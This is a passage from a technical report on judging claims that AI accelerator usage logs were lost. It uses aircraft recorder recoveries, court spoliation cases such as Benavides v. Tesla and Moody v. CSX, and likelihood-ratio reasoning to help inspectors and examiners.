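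The voice recorder is a good reason not to rely only on a manufacturer's software. If an accelerator's InfoROM had a similar fault, NVIDIA's tools might return only part of the record, or reject all of it, even though the flash still held everything.

Search teams also raised several of the aircraft's ordinary computers, which had no crash protection. The results from these computers are probably the most relevant in this section to an accelerator.

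| Unprotected device | Condition of the memory | What BEA recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standby flight instrument | Readable after removal | Fault messages from the last two minutes of the flight |
| Two flight management computers | Readable | Fault messages without accurate times |
| Two flight control data computers | One chip torn out, the other shorted internally | Nothing |
| Recorder for the airline's own use | Badly damaged optical disk | Very little, and nothing new |

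Leaving out the optical disk, three of the five computers returned data. The 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate is about 15% to 95%, and even this is too narrow because the computers came from one crash and were not independent. The three included both flight management computers but neither flight control data computer, so the design or location of each pair may have mattered more than luck.

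These boards had been through a crash that broke up the aircraft and then almost two years in the deep sea, so an accelerator that simply stopped working should be much easier to read. The two failures also fit the laboratory evidence, since the damage had reached the memory chips themselves.

The investigators already had 24 fault messages and warnings, listed by Urdiroz, that the aircraft's maintenance system had transmitted automatically in the flight's last minutes. These showed that the measured airspeeds had dropped and then disagreed, which was consistent with ice in the airspeed probes. But the messages were timed only to the nearest minute, and BEA's director said the investigation could not have been conclusive without the recorders. Monitoring data from an accelerator fleet could be useful in the same way.

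### Short circuits and corrosion

In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan. FlightGlobal reported that BEA couldn't read the memory in either of the aircraft's recorders. Honeywell, which made the recorders, then helped recover data from both.

In the pilots' forum thread *AF 447 Search to resume (part2)*, BJ-ENG (2011) quotes BEA's explanation that Honeywell examined the memory boards in the US on January 5 and 6, 2009, and found short circuits. Once the short circuits were removed, the investigators got "a complete read-out of the data". The forum is a weak source, but the dates fit this accident and FlightGlobal independently reported the same outcome.

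A power failure on an accelerator board might cause this kind of fault. The short circuits were on the boards and the data was intact, but one of the world's most experienced laboratories at first failed to read it. If an operator's own engineers couldn't read a dead board, that would be even weaker evidence that its record was gone. An inspector could ask whether the manufacturer had tried to read it.

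Data recovery was less successful after a Yemenia Airways A310 crashed off the Comoros islands on June 30, 2009. Recovery teams raised its recorders after 60 days at a depth of just over 1,000 meters. Léopold Sartorius, a BEA investigator, told a conference that corrosion was severe and that some of the memory chips were physically damaged. According to Rosenkrans, investigators worked for weeks with help from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) but didn't recover all the data, especially from the voice recorder.

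*A310, vicinity Moroni Comoros, 2009* attributes part of the loss to the poor recording from the cockpit microphone, which made some of the pilots' most useful conversation unrecoverable. Similarly, a laboratory can't recover a month of use that an accelerator never logged.

Yemen later asked for another reading of the recorders. This produced no further information, according to a French government statement published by the National Assembly, which makes it less likely that BEA had missed data that was easy to recover. In a dispute over an accelerator, the operator and the inspector could likewise each have a laboratory read the same chip.

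The Comoros recorders were the same type as those on Air France 447. They spent a tenth as long underwater, at a quarter of the depth, but came out in much worse condition. Sartorius suggested this was because the deep Atlantic was very cold and had almost no salt. Cold could plausibly explain the difference, since it slows corrosion, but deep seawater is about as salty as seawater near the surface. Differences in how well the modules kept water out may also have mattered. Whatever the reason, time underwater was a poor guide to whether a device's memory was readable.

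### Fire and crushing

On November 4, 2025, a UPS cargo plane crashed just after takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and fire consumed most of the aircraft. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* states that investigators downloaded both flight recorders. The voice recorder held 2 hours and 4 minutes of audio, and the data recorder held about 63 hours of data from 24 flights.

The fire had charred the outside of the recorders, according to Tom's Hardware, but their memory was behind insulation. NTSB staff opened the voice recorder's protected module in their laboratory within two days of the crash, and the preliminary report doesn't mention any repairs. Because insulation protected the memory, this case is weak evidence about whether an accelerator's flash would survive in a burning server rack.

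Even protected memory can fail. The Air India Boeing 787 that crashed in June 2025 carried two combined recorders, one at the front and one at the rear. According to preliminary findings quoted by Deccan Herald, India's accident investigators moved the front recorder's memory module, which was in good condition, to a working reference unit and recovered two hours of audio and about 49 hours of flight data. The rear recorder was too badly damaged to download "through conventional means", and when they opened its memory module, they found extensive damage to the memory card.

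That wording leaves open whether a more difficult method would have worked. The front recorder had already captured the crash, so the investigators had less need to find out. Similarly, an examiner who found a complete log on an accelerator's host would have little reason to dissect the accelerator's flash.

The clearest example of a total failure to recover data is the submersible Titan, which imploded in June 2023 while diving to the wreck of the Titanic. Its three onboard computers, which logged the vessel's performance and the sounds of its hull, were crushed into a lump of metal and plastic weighing about 100 pounds. Tom's Hardware's *OceanGate Titan submersibles' catastrophic implosion crushed its computers into twisted mass* summarizes the NTSB's account of the recovery attempt.

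The investigators first tried to locate the memory chips with a CT scanner, but its X-rays couldn't penetrate the lump. They ruled out a stronger scanner because it might damage any surviving data. A US government fire laboratory eventually cut out two circuit boards, which probably came from SSDs. Three memory chips were missing from each, and the remaining chips were cracked and distorted. Nobody recovered any data from them.

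Investigators had more success with Titan's camera, whose memory card survived although its electronics had broken. TechSpot reports that they copied the card, removed another memory chip that might have held encryption keys, and built circuit boards to replace the broken ones. They used these boards and the manufacturer's equipment to recover 12 photographs and nine videos.

Reports differ on how much encryption hindered the investigators. Futurism's *Deep Blue Chip* describes the card as encrypted, with the keys in the camera's broken processor. TechSpot reports that the investigators found no encryption beyond the file-system level. The case is therefore weak evidence that examiners can recover encrypted data when the chip holding the key is dead.

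None of the images came from the final dive. The camera had apparently been saving its footage to the onboard computers, whose drives were destroyed, so the undamaged card held only older material. An examiner could similarly recover the flash from an accelerator board after a fire but find no job records, because those were on host drives that the fire destroyed.

### The crash data that Tesla couldn't find

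Everyone wanted the data in the accident cases, but an accelerator's operator might not. The best-known recent dispute of this kind is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On April 25, 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a couple beside their parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui reconstruct the dispute from court records and interviews. Right after the crash, the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" of what its cameras had detected, and Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. Unlinking normally removes the reference to a file but leaves its contents in place until the system needs the space.

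About two months later, a Florida police investigator took the car's Autopilot and media computers to a Tesla service center. A technician copied some data and said it was corrupted. In later testimony, the technician denied ever switching on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data at the time.

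It matters whether anyone switched the computer on. An expert for the plaintiffs explained that starting it would launch automatic processes, possibly including a software update, in the same storage as the snapshot.

The plaintiffs tried for years to get the snapshot from Tesla, which said it didn't have it. In 2024, they retrieved both computers from the police and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had long experience with Tesla's computers. According to the hacker, Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The hacker refused, and the two sides agreed on another method, which Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, describes as a bit-for-bit copy of the computer's NAND flash.

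In October 2024, the hacker opened the copy on a laptop and within minutes found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. The flash memory had kept the data for five and a half years, probably partly because the computer was switched off for nearly all of that time. Tesla later said in court that the snapshot had been on its own servers all along.

Tesla and the plaintiffs disagree about why the data went missing. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, and argued that Tesla had no reason to hide data showing that the driver had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyers said that too much had gone wrong for the loss to be an accident. Bolado (2025) reports in *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* that one of their experts told the jury that Tesla had deleted the car's data after the crash.

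They also disagree about whether the deletion was automatic. Electrek, which largely follows the plaintiffs' account, accuses Tesla of inventing an automatic deletion feature as an excuse. But Thadani and Siddiqui report court testimony that unlinking was standard practice in Tesla's cars. An Autopilot engineer also testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the copy on the central database. That is hard to reconcile with Tesla having had the data all along, unless it kept more than one copy.

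The case showed that Tesla was wrong when it said the data was unavailable. The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld it on purpose, but she made the company pay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving it.

The Autopilot case is evidence about deletion more than damage, since the computer's memory still worked. It applies best to an accelerator server's host drives and, if they are stored in NAND flash, its management controller's logs. The upload confirmation is a useful precedent because a dead accelerator's host might hold a similar record, such as a log entry showing that a monitoring program had sent its readings to a central database. An inspector would then know that a second copy had existed and where to ask for it.

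Such a recovery may already be impossible on a newer car. Greentheonly said that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that the same method would fail today.

### Why these cases don't give a recovery rate

People are more likely to hear about a recovery that worked, so the successes above probably make recovery look more reliable than it is. Suppose that laboratories attempt 100 difficult recoveries and half succeed. If news outlets cover 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers will see 40 successes and five failures, an apparent success rate of 89%.

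The SKYbrary article lists ten accidents and incidents from 1991 to 2009 in which ordinary avionics memory helped investigators. Its purpose is to show how useful such memory can be, so it naturally leaves out computers that burned or broke, and readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

Reported disputes are even more biased toward successful recoveries. *Benavides v. Tesla* became news because the data turned up. When a company says its data is gone and an examiner confirms it, the case rarely gets coverage. Many lawsuits also settle before anybody examines the device.

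Official accident reports are less prone to this problem because investigators normally publish their findings whether or not the recorders were readable. The two failures among Air France 447's computers became public this way. Someone could use the published reports to count how often investigators' attempts to read a memory succeeded, but no accident laboratory seems to have published such a count. The nearest equivalent is the Utah police-support laboratory's count of phone chips.

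These recoveries also took exceptional effort. The Air France 447 recovery took four underwater searches and a team that had spent months planning for every type of damage. The work on Titan's camera involved the camera's manufacturer and safety agencies from two countries. An inspector with one dead accelerator couldn't expect similar help, although reading an eight-pin flash chip with a clip requires far less of it.

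The severity of the damage biases the cases in the other direction. Most of these devices had been through a crash, and several had spent weeks or months underwater, but few accelerators fail like that. The cases can't show whether the milder damage typical of accelerators outweighs the publicity bias, since none involved a board that had simply stopped working in its rack.

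## How much should a claim that the logs were lost be believed?

Published cases don't supply a recovery rate for dead accelerators, so an inspector has to judge each claim that a board's logs were lost on its own evidence. "Lost" can mean that the board never wrote the record, that something destroyed it, that it still exists in a form nobody can read, or that nobody looked for it.

US courts have dealt with all four in disputes over phones, laptops, trucks and trains. The cases below help show which explanations hold up when somebody checks them. None involves an accelerator, so they can't be used to estimate how often a board's flash survives.

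### Four meanings of "lost"

| Meaning | Example on an accelerator | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | The board failed before the driver next saved its running time | Manuals, and a test on a working board with the same driver version |
| Destroyed | A surge burned out the flash chip | Examination of the chip, and evidence of when the damage happened |
| Present but unreadable | The log is encrypted under a key in the dead AI chip | A raw copy of the flash, and the manufacturer's account of where the key is |
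| Not looked for | The GPU didn't start, so staff put the board in a bin | Repair tickets, recovery quotes, and the board itself |

The logs may never have been written. In US courts, a party who complains about missing data must first show that the data existed, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained in *Tri Tool Inc. v. Hales* (2025). This is easy for records that the manufacturer documents, such as NVIDIA's aggregate error counts, but much harder for a record that an inspector only suspects the board keeps.

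A device's own log can help test such a claim, though it may not settle the matter. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, 2025), a police officer testified to using a taser twice during an arrest and said that each use generates a video. Only one video turned up, and the officer said the other "had somehow been overwritten". But the taser's log showed only one use at the time of the arrest, lasting eight seconds. The trial judge thought the missing video might never have existed, because one use might not have triggered a recording or both uses might have fallen within the same eight seconds.

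With an accelerator, an inspector can often run an experiment instead of guessing. If the operator says a certain driver version doesn't save the running time at shutdown, someone can install that version on an identical board, shut it down, and check whether the time was saved.

If an operator says a record was destroyed, the cause and date matter as much as the loss itself. In *Cox v. Swift Transportation Co. of Arizona LLC* (2019), a trucking company no longer had the engine computer's data from an accident. The data survived the accident, but the computer overwrote it automatically after somebody restarted the truck and drove it. The court found that the company could have downloaded the data first. Similarly, an accelerator operator might truthfully say that the management controller's log no longer covers the day of a failure, even though it did until staff restarted the server a few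 hundred times. An inspector should therefore ask when the record disappeared and what happened to the server between the failure and the loss.

The credibility of a claim that the logs are **present but unreadable** depends on who tried to read them and with what tools. NVIDIA's software returns nothing from a GPU that won't start, even if the flash memory is intact. K&L Gates' *Moulton v. Bane* (2015), a law firm's case summary, describes a man who lost his WhatsApp messages when his service provider failed to transfer them to a new phone. A forensic analyst later recovered them. Encryption is the main exception, because a record may be permanently unreadable if its only key was destroyed with the AI chip.

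An operator can sincerely report that logs were lost without having tried to preserve or recover them. The clearest example is *Moody v. CSX Transportation*, a 2017 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York. In June 2006, a train in a railyard began to move while Wakeesha Moody was crawling under it, and she lost part of a leg. She said the crew had given no warning. The locomotive's event recorder would have shown whether the crew sounded the horn or bell.

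A CSX employee downloaded the recorder's data to a laptop within hours. Reading the data required three files, and the employee apparently sent the wrong file to the company's central archive in place of one of them. The recorder later overwrote its own copy. The employee estimated that the laptop crashed within a year or two, and said it was then sent to the company's offices in Florida. CSX couldn't produce the laptop or say whether anyone had tried to recover its contents.

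CSX told the court that nobody had opened the archived files for four years, although Moody had sued in 2007. Any attempt to open them would have revealed the mistake, and the missing file was probably still on the laptop when the lawsuit began. The judge wrote that the company's explanation "strains credulity" and that she would infer intent from its conduct even if the explanation were true. She decided to tell the jury that it could hold the missing data against CSX.

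The person alleging a loss also has to investigate it. Sidley's *In re CCA Recordings 2255 Litigation*, another law firm's summary, reports that a judge refused an early request for sanctions over reformatted drives. The complaining side's expert hadn't forensically examined the computer, and nothing established that the records had ever been on it.

Operators may also change what they mean by "lost". eDiscovery Today's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Spoliation Leads to Adverse Inference Sanctions* (2025) covers a lawsuit by an aircraft operator, Sky Jet, over a damaged engine. Asked for recordings of the incident, Sky Jet answered "None known". Opposing lawyers then found logbook entries showing that somebody had read out the aircraft's recorders. Sky Jet then said the data no longer existed, and its president later testified that the readouts had never come back from the contractor, Logic Air.

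Logic Air's production manager testified that the company had returned the readouts on two DVDs, in the same box as the recorders. Logic Air produced an email in which Sky Jet had told it not to erase any data. The judge found that Sky Jet had intended to keep the voice recording from its opponent. An inspector can guard against shifting accounts by having the operator state in writing at the start which meaning of "lost" applies and who established it.

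### How much a missing record raises the odds of concealment

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two explanations. Suppose an examiner has checked one board and found no usage record. One explanation is concealment, meaning that somebody acting for the operator deliberately removed the record. The other is that nobody did, and the record is missing for an innocent reason. The ratio is:

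LR = P(no record, if there was concealment) / P(no record, if there was none)

To update a belief, the inspector multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

odds of concealment afterward = odds beforehand × LR

The following three cases are illustrations, and nobody has measured any of their inputs. All three start with a 5% probability of concealment (odds of 1 to 19). They also assume a 90% chance of finding no record if there was concealment, because some attempts at concealment would fail or miss a copy.

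In the first illustration, the reported fault should not have damaged the memory, so an honest operator's board has only a 5% chance of yielding no record. In 2,000 such disputes, 100 operators would be concealing something, and 90 of their boards would yield no record. The other 1,900 operators would be honest, and 95 of their boards would yield no record. Concealment would therefore account for 90 of the 185 boards without a record, or about 49%.

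| Illustration | Chance of no record without concealment | Likelihood ratio | Probability of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault spared the memory | 5% | 18 | 49% |
| A fire destroyed the board | 70% | 1.3 | 6% |
| The log was encrypted under a dead chip's key | 95% | 0.95 | 5% |

After a fire, a missing record is what the inspector should expect either way, so it hardly changes the probability. With a dead key, it changes nothing. (The ratio comes out slightly below 1 only because the example uses 90% throughout. A dead key would also stop an examiner from reading a concealer's log, so the real ratio would be about 1.)

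The 49% figure applies only if someone competent has read the flash chip. If the operator's staff just ran NVIDIA's software on a dead GPU, an honest operator would almost always recover nothing too. The ratio would be about 1 and the probability would stay near 5%, even though the fault had spared the memory. So until someone examines the board, a claim of loss is weak evidence of either concealment or actual loss.

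### How sensitive the result is

The next table keeps the 90% chance of finding no record after concealment and varies the other two inputs.

| Probability of concealment beforehand | Innocent loss 1% | Innocent loss 5% | Innocent loss 20% | Innocent loss 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| 5% | 83% | 49% | 19% | 6% |
| 20% | 96% | 82% | 53% | 24% |

Careful people could easily disagree about whether the chance of innocent loss is 1% or 20%, because no operator has published how often the flash on dead boards is blank. With a 5% prior, the answer is 83% if that chance is 1% and 19% if it is 20%. The 90% input matters much less. In the first illustration, lowering it to 50% gives 34%, and raising it to 100% gives 51%.

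The illustrations also assume that the reported fault really happened and is equally common among honest and dishonest operators. If fires were three times as common among dishonest operators, the ratio for the burned board would triple, and the probability of concealment would rise from 6% to 17%. A fire department report that the fire started in a neighboring company's equipment would remove most of that suspicion.

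The timing of a failure can be strong evidence that it wasn't an accident, but only if the inspector named the board before it failed. Lawyers Weekly's *From a lawnmower to the North Sea* describes a man who said a lawnmower had accidentally run over his phone five days after a court ordered him to disclose evidence. If an inspector asks for one particular accelerator, the chance that it permanently fails within five days is about 1 in 20,000, based on the rate at which A100s were replaced in Delta, an academic supercomputer. But an operator with 10,000 boards would have about a 40% chance of losing at least one of them in the same five days.

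Further evidence multiplies the odds again. Suppose the operator in the first illustration handed over the board immediately, along with a repair ticket from before the dispute, and that 80% of honest operators but only 20% of concealers would do so. The ratio falls from 18 to 4.5, and the probability of concealment from 49% to 19%. Multiplying is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. A late repair ticket and a late handover might both result from one disorganized office, in which case counting them separately would exaggerate their weight.

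Missing evidence alone therefore doesn't prove concealment, which is about as likely as not even in the illustration least favorable to the operator. Proof of concealment also wouldn't show what the record contained, since an operator might be hiding a trade secret, an embarrassing maintenance failure or a breach of some other contract. In Sidley's *Goldman v. Sol Goldman Investments LLC*, a party argued that deleted phone records must have been relevant, or their owner wouldn't have destroyed them. The judge answered that the loss of data isn't by itself grounds to infer that the data would have helped the other side.

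### What failure analysis can say about the cause

Failure analysis means examining broken electronics to work out what broke and how. An engineer photographs the board, X-rays it, measures the resistance of each supply line, and may then open damaged chips to look at the silicon.

The engineer can first compare the damage with the fault the operator reported. A coolant leak should leave residue or corrosion where the liquid ran. If a regulator shorted and destroyed the flash, the board should have a failed regulator with an electrical path to the flash. A flash chip that failed on a board with working regulators needs another explanation.

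A mismatch shows that the operator's account is wrong, but the mistake may be honest. Operators usually diagnose failures from error codes and by swapping parts, without taking the board apart, so a GPU reported as dead might really have had a bad connector.

The engineer can also check whether the damage is concentrated on the flash memory. The flash is small, cool and lightly loaded, so it should rarely be the only broken part on an accelerator board. If it is, deliberate damage becomes more likely. However, a failed flash chip can by itself stop a board from starting, so failed chips should be more common among dead boards than among accelerators in general.

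Signs of earlier work on the chip are also ambiguous. Fresh solder around the flash could come from tampering, a repair shop's work, or an operator's own attempt to recover the data. An invoice or a repair log may distinguish these.

The contents of a chip that still works are evidence too. If the firmware is intact but the InfoROM area is blank, heat or a surge is an unlikely cause because either would probably have damaged both, although heavy rewriting could have weakened the InfoROM's cells. Somebody may have erased the area, or a repair shop may have fitted a new flash chip programmed only with firmware. A power failure between an erase and a rewrite could also leave a blank block, but this should be rare.

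Failure analysis can identify a physical mechanism much more easily than a motive. A burned spot in the silicon shows that too much current flowed there. It often doesn't show where the current came from, and it can't show whether anyone meant it to happen.

*Agdal v. Danis*, a case about a phone, shows that a court may be far from accepting such a finding. According to Midpage's *Agdal v. Danis* (2025), Dillon Danis first reported the phone missing and later said it was broken. Nina Agdal's forensic examiner found that the damage didn't match Danis's testimony and suggested that somebody might have destroyed the phone on purpose. *Dillon Danis allegedly destroyed his own cell phone*, an article on the combat-sports site Calf Kicker, quotes Agdal's lawyers calling deliberate destruction "very likely". The examiner had found that a damaged charging port kept the phone from powering on.

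The court still found the evidence insufficient, and in February 2025 it declined to make Danis pay for more forensic work at that stage. Danis argued that no unique, relevant data was missing. A broken charging port doesn't necessarily damage a phone's memory, so even a convincing finding about the port would not show whether any data was lost. Likewise, proof that someone deliberately broke an accelerator's power connector would not show whether its data was lost if nobody had tried to read its flash.

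No laboratory seems to have published how often it can't determine the cause of damage to a circuit board. The rate could well be high for burned boards, since the fire may have destroyed evidence of what happened before it. An inconclusive result should barely change the inspector's estimate, unless there is reason to think that concealment produces such results more or less often than honest failure does.

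Reading the record can also conflict with finding the cause. Removing the flash chip melts the solder joints that might have shown whether somebody had removed it before. The examiner should photograph and X-ray the joints first, and get both sides' agreement before any irreversible step.

### What counts as lost under Rule 37(e)

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which governs missing electronic data in US federal civil lawsuits, is a useful model because it requires courts to determine whether data is really gone before they consider blame. It wouldn't apply to a regulator's inspection or to anything under the EU's AI Act.

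e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reproduces the rule and the drafting committee's notes on the 2015 revision. Several conditions have to hold before a court can impose anything under it. The party must have had a duty to preserve the data, which usually begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. The party must have failed to take reasonable steps, and the data must have been lost as a result. The committee gives a flooded computer room as an example of a loss that can happen despite reasonable steps, though a court may consider whether the party knew of the risk and protected against it.

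The last condition is that nobody can restore or replace the data through further discovery, the process by which each side obtains evidence from the other and from third parties. If somebody does, the committee says that no further measures should follow. A record in the flash of a dead accelerator board would not count as lost if an examiner could still read it. Even if the flash was ruined, that would matter little if a monitoring database held the same figures.

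If the data really is gone, the consequences depend on harm and intent. If the loss harmed the other side's case, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair that harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing data. The court can presume that the data was unfavorable to the party that lost it, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against that party only if that party meant to deprive the other side of the data. In *Hoffer*, the Second Circuit held that the court must find this intent more likely than not.

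The committee required intent because data lost through carelessness could have favored either side, so the loss isn't evidence of what the data contained. The probability example fits this reasoning. The 49% in the first illustration would fall just short of "more likely than not", and a small change to one guessed input would push it over, which is a good reason not to decide a case on such a figure alone.

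In May 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah decided *OL Private Counsel, LLC v. Olson*, a case that depended on whether anyone could still recover the data. A law firm accused a former employee, Ephraim Olson, of taking confidential documents with help from Timothy Akarapanich. The firm bought Akarapanich's phone, copied at least some of its contents, and sealed it in an envelope, but didn't keep the password. Somebody also deleted the phone's cloud storage, and the two sides disputed who had deleted what.

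A forensic company later examined the phone, but without the password it could make only a limited copy, which left out much of the app data. Olson asked the court to dismiss the whole lawsuit because of the missing data.

Judge Daphne Oberg agreed that the firm should have kept the password, and reasoned that failing to preserve the means of reading data has the same effect as failing to preserve the data. But she refused to impose sanctions yet, because the data might still be recoverable. She gave the firm 21 days to hand the forensic company the phone, the firm's copy of the data, and the password, which the firm had to make reasonable efforts to obtain. Olson could ask for sanctions again if the recovery failed.

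An inspector could treat an encrypted accelerator log in the same way. The operator would hand over the board and any copies, and would have to ask the manufacturer and anyone else who might hold a key. Whether the loss was suspicious would come up only if that failed. The comparison is imperfect because Akarapanich presumably still knew the password, whereas nobody can supply a key that existed only in a burned-out chip.

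Courts have reached similar results in other disputes. In *Moulton v. Bane*, the court made the man whose messages the analyst recovered pay for the recovery but did not punish him. K&L Gates' *No Sanctions for Deletion where Files were Recoverable or Duplicated Elsewhere* (2016) describes a case in which only a fraction of the supposedly destroyed files could not be recovered. K&L Gates' *FRCP 37* summarizes a case in which someone suing an employer said that flooding had destroyed data, and the court ordered the damaged storage devices sent to an expert.

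### The operator's side

An honest operator may have good reasons, such as cost, for not recovering a record. Relativity, a legal software company, describes a lawyer whose technician said that the data on her failed computer was gone. Forensic recovery would have required a considerable sum in advance, and the technician thought it had almost no chance of success. The technician drilled holes in the defective drives to protect her clients' confidentiality. Someone who knew only that a party to a lawsuit had drilled through its drives might suspect it of deliberately destroying evidence.

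Cost is a better excuse for not reconstructing a damaged SSD, which can take weeks of specialist work, than for not reading a small flash chip. Rule 37(e)'s drafting committee says that recovery efforts should be proportionate to the data's importance, and an inspector could apply the same standard. Cost is no longer a reason to refuse if the inspector offers to pay.

An operator has a stronger trade-secret objection to handing over host drives than the board, because the drives may contain model checkpoints, training data and source code, while the board's running-time counter reveals very little. The operator could reasonably insist that the examiner work on site, copy only the flash chip, and give the inspector only the decoded usage figures.

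A warranty return may explain both why the operator no longer has the board and why nobody tried to read it first, since a manufacturer may refuse a claim if somebody has soldered wires to the board. The return should have left a case number, a serial number and a shipping date, which the inspector can ask the manufacturer to confirm. A return made before any request for the board is routine, but an operator who had already received a request could at least have told the inspector before shipping the board.

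In a comparable court case, a woman named Hernandez sold her phone after her lawsuit had begun. EDRM's *Plaintiff Sold Her Cell Phone After Litigation Commenced* (2026) reports that the court found it unreasonable to sell the phone without a backup, and that many attempts to recover the data had failed. But eDiscovery Today's *Sale of Cellphone* (2026) reports that the judge recommended against finding that she meant to deprive her opponent of the data. She explained that she no longer used the phone and needed money for her family, and the judge found this credible. Her opponent also hadn't clearly argued that she acted on purpose.

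A false claim that logs were lost can still be sincere. K&L Gates summarizes a truck-accident case in which the party responsible for the truck's data plausibly but wrongly believed that moving the damaged vehicle had overwritten that data. The court let both sides present evidence about the failure to preserve it and told the jury that it hadn't been preserved. The Tesla dispute also ended without a finding of intent. An accelerator operator could also wrongly believe its logs were lost, since few data-center staff have reason to know that a dead board's flash may still be readable.

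Poor memory is also common and innocent, but it should affect convenient and inconvenient facts alike. eDiscovery Today's *Disposal of Hard Drive* (2025) describes a man named Ogle who had disposed of a laptop's old drive. He blamed changes in his account on failing memory, yet was certain that the drive had held nothing relevant. The judge didn't accept both claims, and awarded the other side the legal costs that the loss of the drive had caused. Similarly, an operator who can't say what a board was used for can't credibly insist that its log was unimportant.

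### What an examiner's report should state

The inspector has to combine the technical findings with facts about the operator's motives and history, which an examiner usually doesn't know. The examiner should therefore estimate how probable the findings are under each explanation, and leave the probability of concealment to the inspector. The report should give:

- the board's part number, serial number and GPU identifier, and how they compare with the operator's records
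- who held the board between the failure and the examination, and whether anyone powered it or worked on it
- the fault the operator reported, the evidence for it, and whether the damage fits
- every memory that might hold a usage record, including those the examiner didn't read, with the reason
- the methods in the order the examiner used them, and whether repeated reads matched
- a hash of each copy, so that another laboratory can confirm it is working from the same data
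- which of the four meanings of "lost" the findings support, and which they rule out
- the innocent explanations the examiner considered, and any further test that could distinguish them from concealment

Where the examiner has no data behind a probability, a range or a plain phrase such as "we would rarely expect this" is more honest than a precise figure. An invented finding might read:

"We read the flash chip three times in circuit and got identical copies. The firmware is intact, but the InfoROM area is blank. We found a failed regulator, as the operator reported, but no sign that it damaged the flash or that anyone had soldered the board before. We would rarely expect this fault to leave the InfoROM blank. Either deliberate erasure or a write interrupted by the power failure would explain it, and we have no data on how often either happens. We did not examine the server's drives, which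 may hold a copy of the missing figures."
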